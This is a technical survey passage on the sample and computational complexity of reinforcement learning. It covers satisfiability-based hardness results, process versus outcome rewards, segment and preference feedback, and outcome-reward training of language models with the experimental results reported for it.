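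To solve a formula, we can therefore build this MDP and run the learning algorithm on it. We can calculate the features and transitions from the formula and check whether an assignment is a solution. The only thing we can't calculate is the chance of a reward at the last step, which depends on the unknown solution, so we always give a reward of 0 there. An algorithm that succeeds with probability 0.9 on the true MDP will still succeed with probability at least 7/8 on this imitation. A fast learning algorithm would therefore give us a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

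So no randomized algorithm can solve these learning problems in polynomial time unless NP = RP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP contains those that a fast randomized algorithm can decide, erring only when the right answer is yes. To cover the case of two actions, Kane and colleagues split each choice among three variables into two steps, which at most roughly squares the number of features.

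They also proved a stronger bound under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any randomized algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, the running time can't be as low as

d^(order log d / log log d).

Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential function.

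The noise is essential here too. If the last step gave the mean reward instead of a random 0 or 1, a single visit would reveal how many variables were still wrong, and we could no longer simulate the rewards without knowing the solution. With deterministic rewards, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm solves such problems in time of order dH.

### An exponential bound

The quasi-polynomial bound was not the best possible. After quasi-polynomially many episodes, an algorithm has a reasonable chance of seeing a reward at the last step, which could help it find the solution. Making the reward exponentially rare would prevent this, but an exponential function of the distance to the solution isn't a low-degree polynomial, so V* would no longer be linear in a small number of features.

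Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* by dividing the episode into rounds. Each variable comes up once per round. The chance of a reward is a product of factors, one per round, and each factor is a low-degree polynomial that decreases as the learner flips more variables in that round. The learner's history determines the factors for completed rounds, so the features can include them as known numbers. The best policy needs at most the current round and the next one to reach the solution, so only two factors depend on the hidden solution and the degree stays low. The product can still become exponentially small over many rounds.

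A learner could avoid this by flipping nothing, which would keep every factor at 1, so the MDP forces it to flip variables in unsatisfied clauses at the start of each round. To guarantee enough such clauses, the proof uses formulas in which each variable appears in only a few clauses, and which are either satisfiable or have a fixed fraction of unsatisfied clauses under every assignment. Known results about approximation show that these formulas are nearly as hard as 3-SAT in general. The episode ends if the learner satisfies more clauses than an unsatisfiable formula of this kind allows, since this proves that the formula is satisfiable.

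Under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, the resulting problems with three actions take time exponential in

min{d^(1/4), H^(1/4)},

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If d is at least H^(log H), the exponent rises to about √H.

The best known algorithms take time exponential in min{d, √H}, again ignoring logarithms. The learner can get d in the exponent by trying a fine grid of possible weights and testing the policy implied by each one. It can get √H by dividing the episode into √H blocks of √H steps, searching every path within a block, and using the linear features to carry values from one block to the next. With 400 steps and two actions, each block has 2^20 paths, compared with 2^400 for the whole episode. Errors can grow only at the twenty block boundaries instead of at every step.

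Kane and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves open whether the exponent √H is also necessary when the number of features is only polynomial in H. The bounds also give little information about problems of moderate size. With 10,000 features and 10,000 steps, d^(1/4) and H^(1/4) are both 10, and e^10 is only about 22,000.

### Assumptions that allow fast algorithms

Whether noisy rewards make computation hard depends on what we assume about the features. They don't under linear Bellman completeness, the assumption mentioned earlier that dynamic programming keeps value functions linear.

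*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) gives a fast algorithm for such problems with deterministic transitions, noisy rewards and random starting states. It adds random noise to the learner's estimates, but only in directions of the feature space that the data do not cover. The noise encourages the learner to explore those directions without changing its other estimates. The method relies on deterministic transitions to keep the estimates accurate in the directions the data do cover, and the paper leaves random transitions as an open problem.

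*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) took a different approach, in which the learner first finds a set of policies that together cover all the relevant feature directions. It then estimates the weights of the reward function and plans as if the rewards were deterministic. When the set of actions is finite, the learner can find the best action in a state by checking each one, so the whole procedure is fast without the assumption that some harder optimization problem is easy to solve.

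These algorithms don't contradict the satisfiability bounds, because Bellman completeness also requires the expected reward for each step to be linear in the features. In the 2022 construction, the expected reward before the last step is zero everywhere except at the solution. A low-degree polynomial can describe V* and Q* because they change gradually with the distance to the solution, but it generally can't describe a reward that is nonzero at only one assignment.

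### Enough samples but too little time

The satisfiability problems have a computational-statistical gap, meaning that polynomially many samples are enough to solve them, but under standard assumptions no algorithm can do so in polynomial time. Kane and colleagues believe they were the first to find such a gap in reinforcement learning with function approximation.

Knowing the transition model doesn't close this gap. We can calculate every transition from the formula, so the same proof would apply if we gave the formula to the learning algorithm. A learner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need any samples here, because it could solve the formula and go straight to the solution, but that power wouldn't reduce the number of trials needed in the 21-level tree with a hidden reward.

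## Does it matter whether reward is seen at every step or only at the end?

In the 21-level tree, a learner that sees a reward after every step has no advantage over one that sees only the total at the end, because every reward before the last is 0.

Theorists call a reward for each step a process reward and a single reward for the whole trajectory an outcome reward. Process rewards give the learner at least as much information, since it can add them up to get the outcome reward. When the early rewards aren't all zero, process rewards can give exponentially more information. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, using problems with only two steps.

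### Two rewards that cancel

In their problems, the learner picks one of many directions, each a vector of length 1 with d entries. Picking a direction leads to a state that belongs to that direction, and the learner gets one reward for the first step and another for the second. One hidden direction, v, is the best. If x is the dot product of the chosen direction and v, the mean rewards are

first step: (1/3) · (max{0, x - 2/3} + x + 1)

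second step: (1/3) · (1 - x).

The x in the first reward cancels the -x in the second, so the total is

2/3 + (1/3) · max{0, x - 2/3}.

The directions are far enough apart that the dot product of any two is at most 2/3. The total is therefore 7/9 for the hidden direction and 2/3 for every other one.

The transitions are deterministic and the same in every problem, so the learner knows them from the start. Its choice in the second step makes no difference.

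The four compass directions are enough to show the effect. If north is the hidden direction, the rewards are:

| Direction chosen | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 7/9 | 0 | 7/9 |
| east | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| south | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| west | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A learner that goes south and sees a second reward of 2/3 knows that the hidden direction is north. If it sees only the total reward, it can rule out south but can't tell which of the other three directions is the hidden one.

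The second reward is a linear function of the d-dimensional vector v, so if the rewards had no noise, d trials would be enough to find v by solving linear equations. Chen and colleagues use noisy rewards. With process feedback, the learner needs on the order of d²/epsilon² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, but with outcome feedback it needs exponentially many in d, even to come within 0.1 of the best value with probability 3/4.

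Their construction can fit 1,048,576 directions in 69 dimensions. Without noise, a learner with process rewards then needs at most 69 trials. A learner with outcome rewards has to search for the one good direction, which takes the same 943,718 trials as in the tree. The large number of actions isn't essential, because twenty choices between two actions could replace the single choice of direction.

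Each reward has a simple form that statisticians call a generalised linear function, meaning a fixed function of one weighted sum of d features. But the result depends on the two linear parts cancelling exactly. If the second reward were (1/3) · (1 - 0.9x), a tenth of the linear part would remain in the total. Without noise, about 69 trials would again be enough. With noise, the learner would need roughly 100 times as many samples as with the full linear part, a large increase but not an exponential one.

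### Coverability

Chen and colleagues also show a condition under which outcome rewards are enough. It uses coverability, which *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) introduced to connect learning from a fixed data set with learning by exploration.

Data drawn from a fixed distribution μ over states and actions at step h are useful for evaluating a policy only if μ gives enough weight to the states and actions that the policy visits. If P(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at that step, then the largest value of P(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all states, actions and policies in the class measures how badly μ covers the policies. The coverability C is found by choosing μ at each step to make this largest value as small as possible, then taking the maximum over steps.

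Xie and colleagues proved that C can also be calculated without finding μ. Each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can visit it at step h. We add these probabilities over all pairs, and C is the largest such sum at any step.

Each reachable state-action pair in a deterministic MDP with a fixed start therefore contributes exactly 1, so C is the largest number of pairs reachable at any one step. In the four-leaf tree, 2 pairs are reachable at the first choice and 4 at the second, so C is 4. A tree with H levels has 2^(H-2) states at the last choice, with two actions each, so C is 2^(H-1). With 21 levels, C is 1,048,576, the number of leaves.

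C can be far smaller than the number of states or paths. Suppose every action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability. Each state then contributes 1/1,000 for each action, so with two actions the sum at the next step is 2. In the earlier task with twenty choices, where the state records only the previous choice, C is 4 although there are 1,048,576 paths.

For a learner with outcome rewards, Chen and colleagues prove that on the order of

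C · H³ · ln(N) / epsilon²

episodes are enough, ignoring further logarithms. N is the size of the largest class of candidate functions, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The candidates must include Q* and the true reward function. There must also be a class of functions that contains the result of one step of dynamic programming from any candidate, which is a form of Bellman completeness. Under similar assumptions, Xie and colleagues need on the order of C · H² · ln(N)/epsilon² episodes with process rewards. Seeing only the total therefore multiplies the guarantee by about H, or 20 for a task with twenty steps.

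The extra factor comes from how the algorithm determines which actions contributed to the total reward. It tries each new policy H times, once for every h from 1 to H, following the new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. Episodes that switch after step 7 and those that switch after step 8 differ only in which policy chooses the eighth action and what follows from it. Comparing their totals shows how much the new policy's eighth action adds.

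In the tree, the upper and lower bounds agree up to factors polynomial in H. There is one candidate function for each leaf, so ln(N) is only about 14 with 21 levels, and C is the only exponential term in the guarantee. C depends on the transitions and the policy class but not on the rewards, so a learner that knows the transition model can calculate C before its first trial. The learner can then estimate how long the search might take, but knowing this does not shorten the search.

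The guarantee is also consistent with the exponential lower bound for the problem with hidden directions, because C is at least the number of directions there. With process rewards, the learner could avoid searching all the directions, even though they were hard to cover, because the second reward was linear. A guarantee based on coverability still holds with outcome rewards, but one based on the form of the reward function may not.

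Linear rewards keep their form when summed, because the sum of linear functions with the same weights is also linear. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, used this to estimate the reward of every state-action pair from episode totals alone, by least squares. With known transitions and a moderate number of states, the learner can achieve very low regret. If the losses come from a fixed distribution, the regret of the algorithms in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

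A similar result holds for learning from a fixed data set. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the data cover states and actions well, outcome rewards require more samples than process rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon. This counters the common view that outcome rewards are much harder to learn from because the data would have to cover whole trajectories.

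### A simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions

The general algorithm needs separate candidates for the value function and the reward function. If the transitions are deterministic, the value function is enough.

In a deterministic MDP, the reward for a step is the value of the action minus the value of the best action in the next state. Adding this up over a trajectory gives its total reward:

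R = sum over h of [ Q*(s_h, a_h) - max over a' of Q*(s_(h+1), a') ].

Pairing most of the terms rearranges the formula into the best value at the start, minus the loss from each action that was not the best one. In the four-leaf tree with rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0 at s3 to s6, the best value at s0 is 0.5. Going to s1 loses 0.1, because the best total from there is 0.4, and then going to s3 loses another 0.1. This gives a total of 0.5 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.3, which matches the reward at s3.

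The same formula turns any candidate value function f into a prediction of the total reward for every path. Chen and colleagues build their second algorithm on this. In each round, the learner picks the candidate with the highest value of

λ · (best value at the start according to f) - (sum of squared errors of f's predictions so far),

where λ is a constant that sets how optimistic the learner is. It then takes the actions that f rates highest and records the total reward. On this path f predicts no losses, so the total should equal f's value at the start. If it is lower, the error counts against f in every later round.

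This algorithm runs only one episode per round. It doesn't need a class of reward functions or Bellman completeness, only that the candidates include Q*. It takes on the order of C · H⁴ · ln(N)/epsilon² episodes, a factor of H more than the general algorithm. If episodes start in random states, C is an average over the starting states.

In the 21-level tree, a total reward of 0 is evidence against only one candidate, so this algorithm still has to test the leaves one at a time.

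The formula fails when transitions are random, because the learner may by chance reach a better or worse state than expected. The difference between the two values then includes luck as well as reward.

### Why not learn the rewards first?

Fitting a reward model to the observed totals and then using an ordinary algorithm that expects a reward for every step can fail forever, even with known deterministic transitions. Chen and colleagues show this with a small example.

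Both actions in the first state lead to the same second state, where the learner chooses between a1 and a2. It has two candidate reward models:

| Model | First step | a1 in second state | a2 in second state | Total with a1 | Total with a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| false | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner starts with a2, it gets a total of 0.39, which fits both models equally well. It may therefore settle on the false model, which rates a2 above a1. As long as it keeps choosing a2, it gets no evidence against this model and loses 0.01 in every episode.

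Optimism about values does not solve the problem. One of the candidate value functions in the example assigns 0.59 to the first step and gives a2 the highest value in the second state. Measured against the false rewards, this function has a squared error of 0.04 per episode, while the true Q* has an error of 0.08. The learner will therefore never discard the overoptimistic function while keeping the true one.

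The general algorithm avoids this trap by choosing the value function and the reward model together. Each pair's score rises with its value at the start and falls with two kinds of error: how badly the reward model predicts the totals, and how badly the value function fits that reward model. The value function that starts at 0.59 has errors with either reward model, so the learner eventually rejects it. Two pairs without errors remain, one with the true rewards and a value of 0.40, and one with the false rewards and a value of 0.39. The learner picks the first pair, tries a1, and gets 0.40, where the false model predicted 0.38.

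### Feedback on parts of an episode

Feedback can also come at intervals between every step and the end of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into m segments of equal length and gives the learner feedback at the end of each one. The paper covers problems with few enough states to list, and studies known transitions separately so that only the rewards have to be learned.

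They compare two kinds of feedback. With sum feedback, the learner sees the total of the noisy rewards in the segment. With binary feedback, it sees only a 1 or a 0, like a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the mean rewards in the segment add up to x, the probability of a 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(-x)).

This S-shaped function, the sigmoid, is steep around x = 0 and almost flat when x is far from 0.

With sum feedback, the number of segments, m, hardly affects the regret. For K episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, the algorithm has a regret of order SA · √(HK), and m appears only in a logarithm. The lower bound does not depend on m. More segments give the learner more observations, but each one covers fewer steps. These effects cancel because the learner only needs to estimate the total reward of a whole episode. When there is only one segment, the bound improves on that of Efroni and colleagues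 by a factor of √H, because the learner begins with a set of policies chosen by experimental design.

With binary feedback, the number of segments can matter enormously. If mean rewards lie between -r and r, regret grows in proportion to

exp(H · r / (2m)),

apart from other factors. Du, Winnicki and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size. For episodes of 100 steps with r = 0.5, the setting of their experiments, the factor is:

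| Segments, m | Largest total in a segment | Factor in the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 148 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The cause is the flat part of the sigmoid. Suppose one policy earns 50 in an episode and another earns 45. With a single segment, even the worse policy gets a thumbs down less than once in 10^19 episodes. With twenty segments, the better policy earns 2.5 per segment and the worse one 2.25, so they get a thumbs up about 92% and 90% of the time. The learner can measure this difference with a reasonable number of episodes.

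In simulations with nine states and five actions, regret over 30,000 episodes fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. In a smaller three-state problem with sum feedback, regret barely changed with the number of segments.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both results to large state spaces in which the rewards and transitions are linear in d features. With sum feedback and known transitions, the best possible regret is of order d · √(HK), up to logarithms, whatever the number of segments. With binary feedback, they prove a lower bound of order

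exp(H · r / (2m)) · d · √(Km).

Because of the √m, very short segments do not minimize this bound. In the 100-step example, the bound is lowest at 50 segments, where the total in each segment is at most 1. Answers about shorter segments are closer to coin flips.

The same paper lets the learner choose segment lengths after seeing the trajectory, and finds that equal lengths give the best guarantee. Each segment weakens the guarantee by an amount that grows exponentially with its length, so the harm from one long segment outweighs the gain from shortening the others.

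The results for sum feedback assume either a moderate number of states and actions or linear rewards. They therefore don't contradict the hidden-direction problem, where replacing two rewards with their sum made learning exponentially harder. The first reward in that problem is nonlinear, with a kink at x = 2/3, and only this kink remains in the sum.

In the 21-level tree, dividing the episode into segments does not help with either kind of feedback, because every segment except the last has a total reward of 0 whichever path the learner takes.

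In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, the learner receives even less information. It sees only the total reward, not the states it visited, and its regret must grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. In a deterministic MDP with known transitions and a fixed start state, hiding the states makes no difference, because the learner can work them out from its actions.

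### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one. In the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers commonly use for such comparisons, a trajectory with total reward R1 wins against one with total reward R2 with probability

e^(β · R1) / (e^(β · R1) + e^(β · R2)).

A larger β makes the trajectory with the higher total reward more likely to be preferred. This feedback is a weaker signal than an outcome reward because it is binary and depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the probability, so the feedback contains no information about the general level of rewards.

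Chen and colleagues adapt their general algorithm to preferences by comparing each new trajectory with one from the reference policy. They also subtract the reference policy's estimated reward from the value at the start. Otherwise the learner could make a candidate look better by raising all its rewards, and no comparison would provide evidence against it.

The number of episodes is again of order C · H³ · ln(N)/epsilon², but multiplied by a factor that depends on β, which is 4e^(2β)/β² in the proof. With total rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 30 for β = 1, about 3,500 for β = 5 and about 19 million for β = 10. When β is 10, a trajectory with a reward of 0.6 beats one with a reward of 0 in 99.8% of comparisons, and a trajectory with a reward of 1 beats it in more than 99.99%. Comparing both with the same poor trajectory is therefore a slow way to find out which is better, while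 a single direct comparison would usually be enough.

The exponential factor may therefore come partly from the choice of comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) proposes a different way of exploring to avoid a cost that is exponential in the size of the rewards. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Even with better-chosen comparisons, the learner would still have to search the tree, because each comparison involves at most two of the 1,048,576 leaves. If neither leaf has the reward, the two outcomes of the comparison are equally likely.

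## Does the argument apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing a response is a deterministic MDP with known transitions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action produces the next state by appending a token. Only the reward for the finished response is unknown. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 if, for example, the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, and 0 otherwise. Where no program can judge the response, developers often use a reward model, a neural network trained to predict people's ratings.

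Theorists call this the token-level MDP. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) point out in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the MDP's "deterministic, known transition dynamics" make it statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, where the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. Two different responses never turn into the same text, so the states form a tree, as in Du and colleagues' lower bounds.

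These transitions contain no information about the task. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write paths through a graph whose edges the models had to learn. If a model writes a step between two unconnected nodes, the text still grows by one node name, and the mistake affects only the reward. In the token-level description, everything the model has yet to learn about the graph is therefore part of the reward function.

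Sometimes even the reward function is known. For example, a program that checks formal proofs is usually public, so a learner could in principle study its code. The difficulty is then computational, as in the satisfiability problems.

### Guessing 100 tokens

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10^469 possible responses of 100 tokens. A tree with two actions at each step would need about 1,561 steps to have as many leaves. If only one response is right, a uniform guess succeeds with probability near 10^-470. Many responses may count as right, because most verifiers check only the final answer. But random token strings are almost never readable text, let alone solutions.

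Reinforcement learning normally starts from a base model already trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token. If the base model answers a prompt correctly once in 1,000 attempts, it needs 1,000 samples on average for its first success, and 2,302 for a 90% chance of at least one. If the only correct response is 100 tokens long, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 93% to reach that 1-in-1,000 success rate.

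Checking each token as the model writes it would also make the search manageable, because the learner could try tokens in the first position until the verifier accepted one, then move on to the next.

| Source of guesses | Feedback | Tries until the first right response |
|---|---|---|
| uniform guessing | on the whole response | about 10^470 on average |
| base model that succeeds once in 1,000 | on the whole response | 1,000 on average |
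| every token in turn | on each token | at most 5 million |

### Agents that use tools and websites

A language model no longer fits this setting when it acts on something other than its own text. If it clicks a link or runs a search, the next state includes the returned page, which the model can't work out in advance. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, therefore model such agents with an unknown transition rule and a state that the agent only partly observes.

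The exponential lower bounds still apply to language model agents in the worst case, but many of the positive results don't, because those results rely on deterministic transitions or on being able to return to an earlier state. For example, an agent can repeat a calculation and get the same result, but it may not be able to restore a website to how it was an hour ago.

Liu and colleagues also show how hard it is to judge early actions from a final outcome. They tested critics, which are networks that predict future reward, in a simulated household and a simulated online shop. From the same point in an episode, they tried several actions, completed the episode several times after each one, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as the results. The critics' accuracy fell towards chance for decisions far from the end. Liu and colleagues then trained the critic to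 predict eventual success as well, and relied on that prediction only when it was accurate. This raised the agents' success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over other methods.

### What the base model contributes

Foster and colleagues count separately how many responses the learner sends to the verifier and how many it has to sample from a model. Their target policy maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. They measure the base model's quality by its coverage coefficient C. This is the largest value, over all responses, of the target policy's probability of giving the response divided by the base model's probability of giving it. If the target policy gives a response half the time and the base model gives it once in 2,000 attempts, C is at least 1,000.

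When differences in reward are linear in d features, the number of reward queries can be polynomial in d however poor the coverage is. The number of samples can't. Foster and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1 and at least 1/β³ features, a learner needs on the order of

min{ C, exp(1/(2β)) }

samples in the worst case, unless it sends at least an eighth of all possible responses to the verifier. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the second term is about 22,000. In the problem behind the proof, one hidden response has a high reward, and the learner sees a response's features only after sampling it. It can either search the space of weights blindly or keep sampling until the hidden response turns up.

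The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many responses from the base model but queries the reward only when a response's features differ enough from those it has already tested. The number of reward queries doesn't depend on C, although the number of samples does. This is most useful when rewards are expensive, for example when people have to rate the responses.

The coverage ratio can be much smaller for single tokens than for whole responses. If the target policy gives every token at most twice the probability that the base model does, the ratio for a response of 100 tokens can reach 2^100, or about 10^30. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm whose running time depends on the ratio for single tokens, even though the reward comes only at the end. It requires the target policy to have a particular linear form at every token. This makes a version of the value function linear in the features,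 so the requirement is much like the earlier assumption that Q* is exactly linear.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how pretraining produces coverage. It defines a coverage profile as the probability, over prompts and good responses, that the base model gives a response at most 1/N of the probability that a good policy gives it. The paper proves that this quantity determines, up to constants, how far best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, falls short of the good policy. For example, if there are 10% of prompts that a base model almost never answers correctly, the best of 1,000 samples will still be wrong on about 10% of prompts. The paper describes the role of coverage in reinforcement learning itself as less well understood.

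Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage because its errors add up over a response. Suppose a model's predictions are worse than the true distribution by 0.1 units of cross-entropy per token. Over 100 tokens the total is 10, and the paper's general bound on the coverage profile for N = 1,000 is then

10 / ln(1,000/e) ≈ 1.7,

which says nothing about a probability. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, the total error grew with the length of the response but the coverage profile did not. Coverage also sometimes got worse during training while the total error was still improving, so a lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

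### Policy gradients and the base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how many reward queries a standard training method needs when it starts from a given base model. In their setting, each prompt x has exactly one correct response, which consists of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k. The model's probability for each possible next token is proportional to exp(w·φ), where φ is a fixed list of features of the text up to and including that token. Training changes only the weights w.

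They assume that some weight vector w* of norm 1 always scores the right next token at least γ higher than any other token, provided all the earlier tokens are right. Feature vectors have norm at most 1. This margin assumption is close to the condition in Du and colleagues' theorem on linear policies, where a learner still had to search the whole tree despite a clear margin in every state.

The learner samples a response y, gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and updates the weights by

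w ← w + η · r · (gradient of log p(y | x)),

where η is the step size. A wrong response changes nothing, so the model learns only by imitating its right responses. Wang and colleagues prove the same in their path-finding problem. GRPO, a popular method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, but it also learns nothing about correctness from a group in which every response is wrong. With 16 responses per group and a success rate of one in 1,000, only about 1.6% of groups contain a right response.

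If the model that generates the responses gives the right one with probability at least α on a fixed share of prompts, the basic method reduces the expected error on those prompts to ε after about

1 / (α · γ² · ε)

updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. With α = 0.001, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this is a billion. A better version first tries the current model and searches with the base model only if that fails. It makes only about 1/γ² mistakes during training, each costing up to about 1/α queries, while every other prompt takes a single query. The total falls to

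(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

or 11 million in the example. Apart from logarithms, neither number depends on the length of the response or the size of the vocabulary, except through α.

For the error over all prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile. If we rank the prompts by the base model's probability of giving the right response, the likelihood quantile at ε is the probability at the point where a fraction ε of prompts lies below. Suppose the ranking looks like this:

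| Share of prompts | Probability of the right response |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.001 |
| 5% | 10^-470 |

The quantile at 10% is 0.001, so with γ = 0.01 the learner can reach an error of 10% with about 10 million queries. The quantile at 4% is 10^-470, so the guarantee for an error of 4% requires about 10^474 queries. The base model can still produce the last 5% of responses, but "beyond the support of the base model" here means that their probability is exponentially small in N.

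This barrier also applies to methods other than policy gradients. For margins below 1/N, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct base models and features for which any algorithm that sees only outcome rewards needs nearly as many queries. Better pretraining can't always remove the barrier either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining method can end up with a quantile no better than uniform guessing. With substantially more, ordinary pretraining already reaches an error of about ε, so reinforcement learning can add little. However, this comparison assumes that pretraining uses correct answers to prompts from the same distribution, whereas a language model learns from general text and can start far from its best performance on a particular task.

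Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed that outcome rewards need only polynomially more data than process rewards when the data already cover the relevant states and actions. This does not contradict the barrier, because here the learner has to produce a correct response before it can learn from one.

The barrier appeared in a simulation with 128-token responses, a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and prompts clustered around 32 centres. For four of these centres, the base model gave the right response with probability below 10^-12. Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps, with 1,024 samples per step, improved none of the four, and the overall error stopped falling. With a reward for each correct token, the average probability of a right response at the four centres rose and the overall error kept falling. Outcome rewards were expected to fail at these centres because about 512,000 samples there would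 produce a success less than once in a million runs if the probabilities stayed below 10^-12.

The paper also compares a real base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with its post-trained version on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 responses per problem. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile for larger values of ε, but both models had a quantile of zero for small values. This is weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 94% chance of failing all 64.

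### Checking partial work

With a reward for every token, the relevant quantity is the probability of the least likely right token, given that everything before it is right. Under uniform guessing this is 1/k, however long the response is. The number of queries is then at most about

(N · k + 1/ε) / γ²,

again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and the earlier values of γ and ε, this is 50 billion. If the base model gives every right token a probability of at least 1/2, it falls to about 3 million, even though the whole response may have a probability of only 2^-100.

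How much these checks help depends on how the difficulty is spread across the tokens. Suppose two base models each give the right 100-token response once in 1,000 attempts. If one gives every correct token a probability of 93%, checking each token finds the response in about 107 tries. If the other gives 99 of the correct tokens a probability of 100% and the remaining one 0.1%, it needs about 1,099 tries, slightly more than without the checks. Process rewards therefore help little when a problem depends on a single unlikely idea.

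The theory also assumes perfect checks. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, note that a step can be logically correct without bringing the model closer to an answer. Their method instead takes a list of intermediate results from a reference solution and gives credit for each one the model reaches. The model earns full credit for reaching the final answer, even by another route.

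The signal-to-noise ratio of the training updates is the size of the average update relative to its random variation. If a task has n steps and the model gets through each one with probability p, the ratio is of order p^(n/2) when only the final outcome is rewarded, and of order 1/√n when the reward is a total score that includes partial credit. For twenty steps with p = 1/2, these ratios are about 0.001 and 0.22. The chance of completing all twenty steps is one in 1,048,576, the same as the chance of picking the right leaf of a 21-level binary tree at random.

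Fu and colleagues tested the method with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on artificial mathematics problems of increasing length. The table shows success rates after 400 million training tokens.

| Training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| reward for logically consistent steps | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
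| credit for intermediate results, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Outcome rewards worked well on short problems and hardly at all on longer ones. Rewarding logical consistency did no better on the longer problems, so a process reward must measure progress to be useful.

They also trained a model on problems it had failed in all 16 attempts. With responses limited to about 4,000 tokens, it never reached a final answer during training, but training with partial credit still improved its results when the limit was later raised to 16,000 tokens. The benefit was less clear on ordinary competition problems. For example, on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the success rate rose from 51.0% for the base model to 53.5% with partial credit and 56.0% with GRPO.

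### Does training add abilities?

If outcome rewards only reinforce responses that the base model already produces, a trained model should lose its advantage over the base model when both get many attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is right. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models catch up as k grows. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their finding as saying that training improves pass@1 but doesn't enlarge the set of solvable problems, and sometimes shrinks it. *ProRL* (2025) argues instead that longer training expands what a model can solve.

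Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the newest evidence in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO and tested them on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using up to 512 responses per problem. They also built a hybrid that samples from the base model except where the base and trained models' most likely next tokens differ. At those positions, about 4% of the total, it uses the trained model's choice.

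| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.26% | 31.02% | 43.29% | 61.64% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.77% | 39.41% | 51.85% | 61.40% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 18.98% | 41.69% | 54.73% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.77% | 38.64% | 50.18% | 68.33% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.32% | 50.10% | 57.35% | 66.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.16% | 51.69% | 58.31% | 72.50% |

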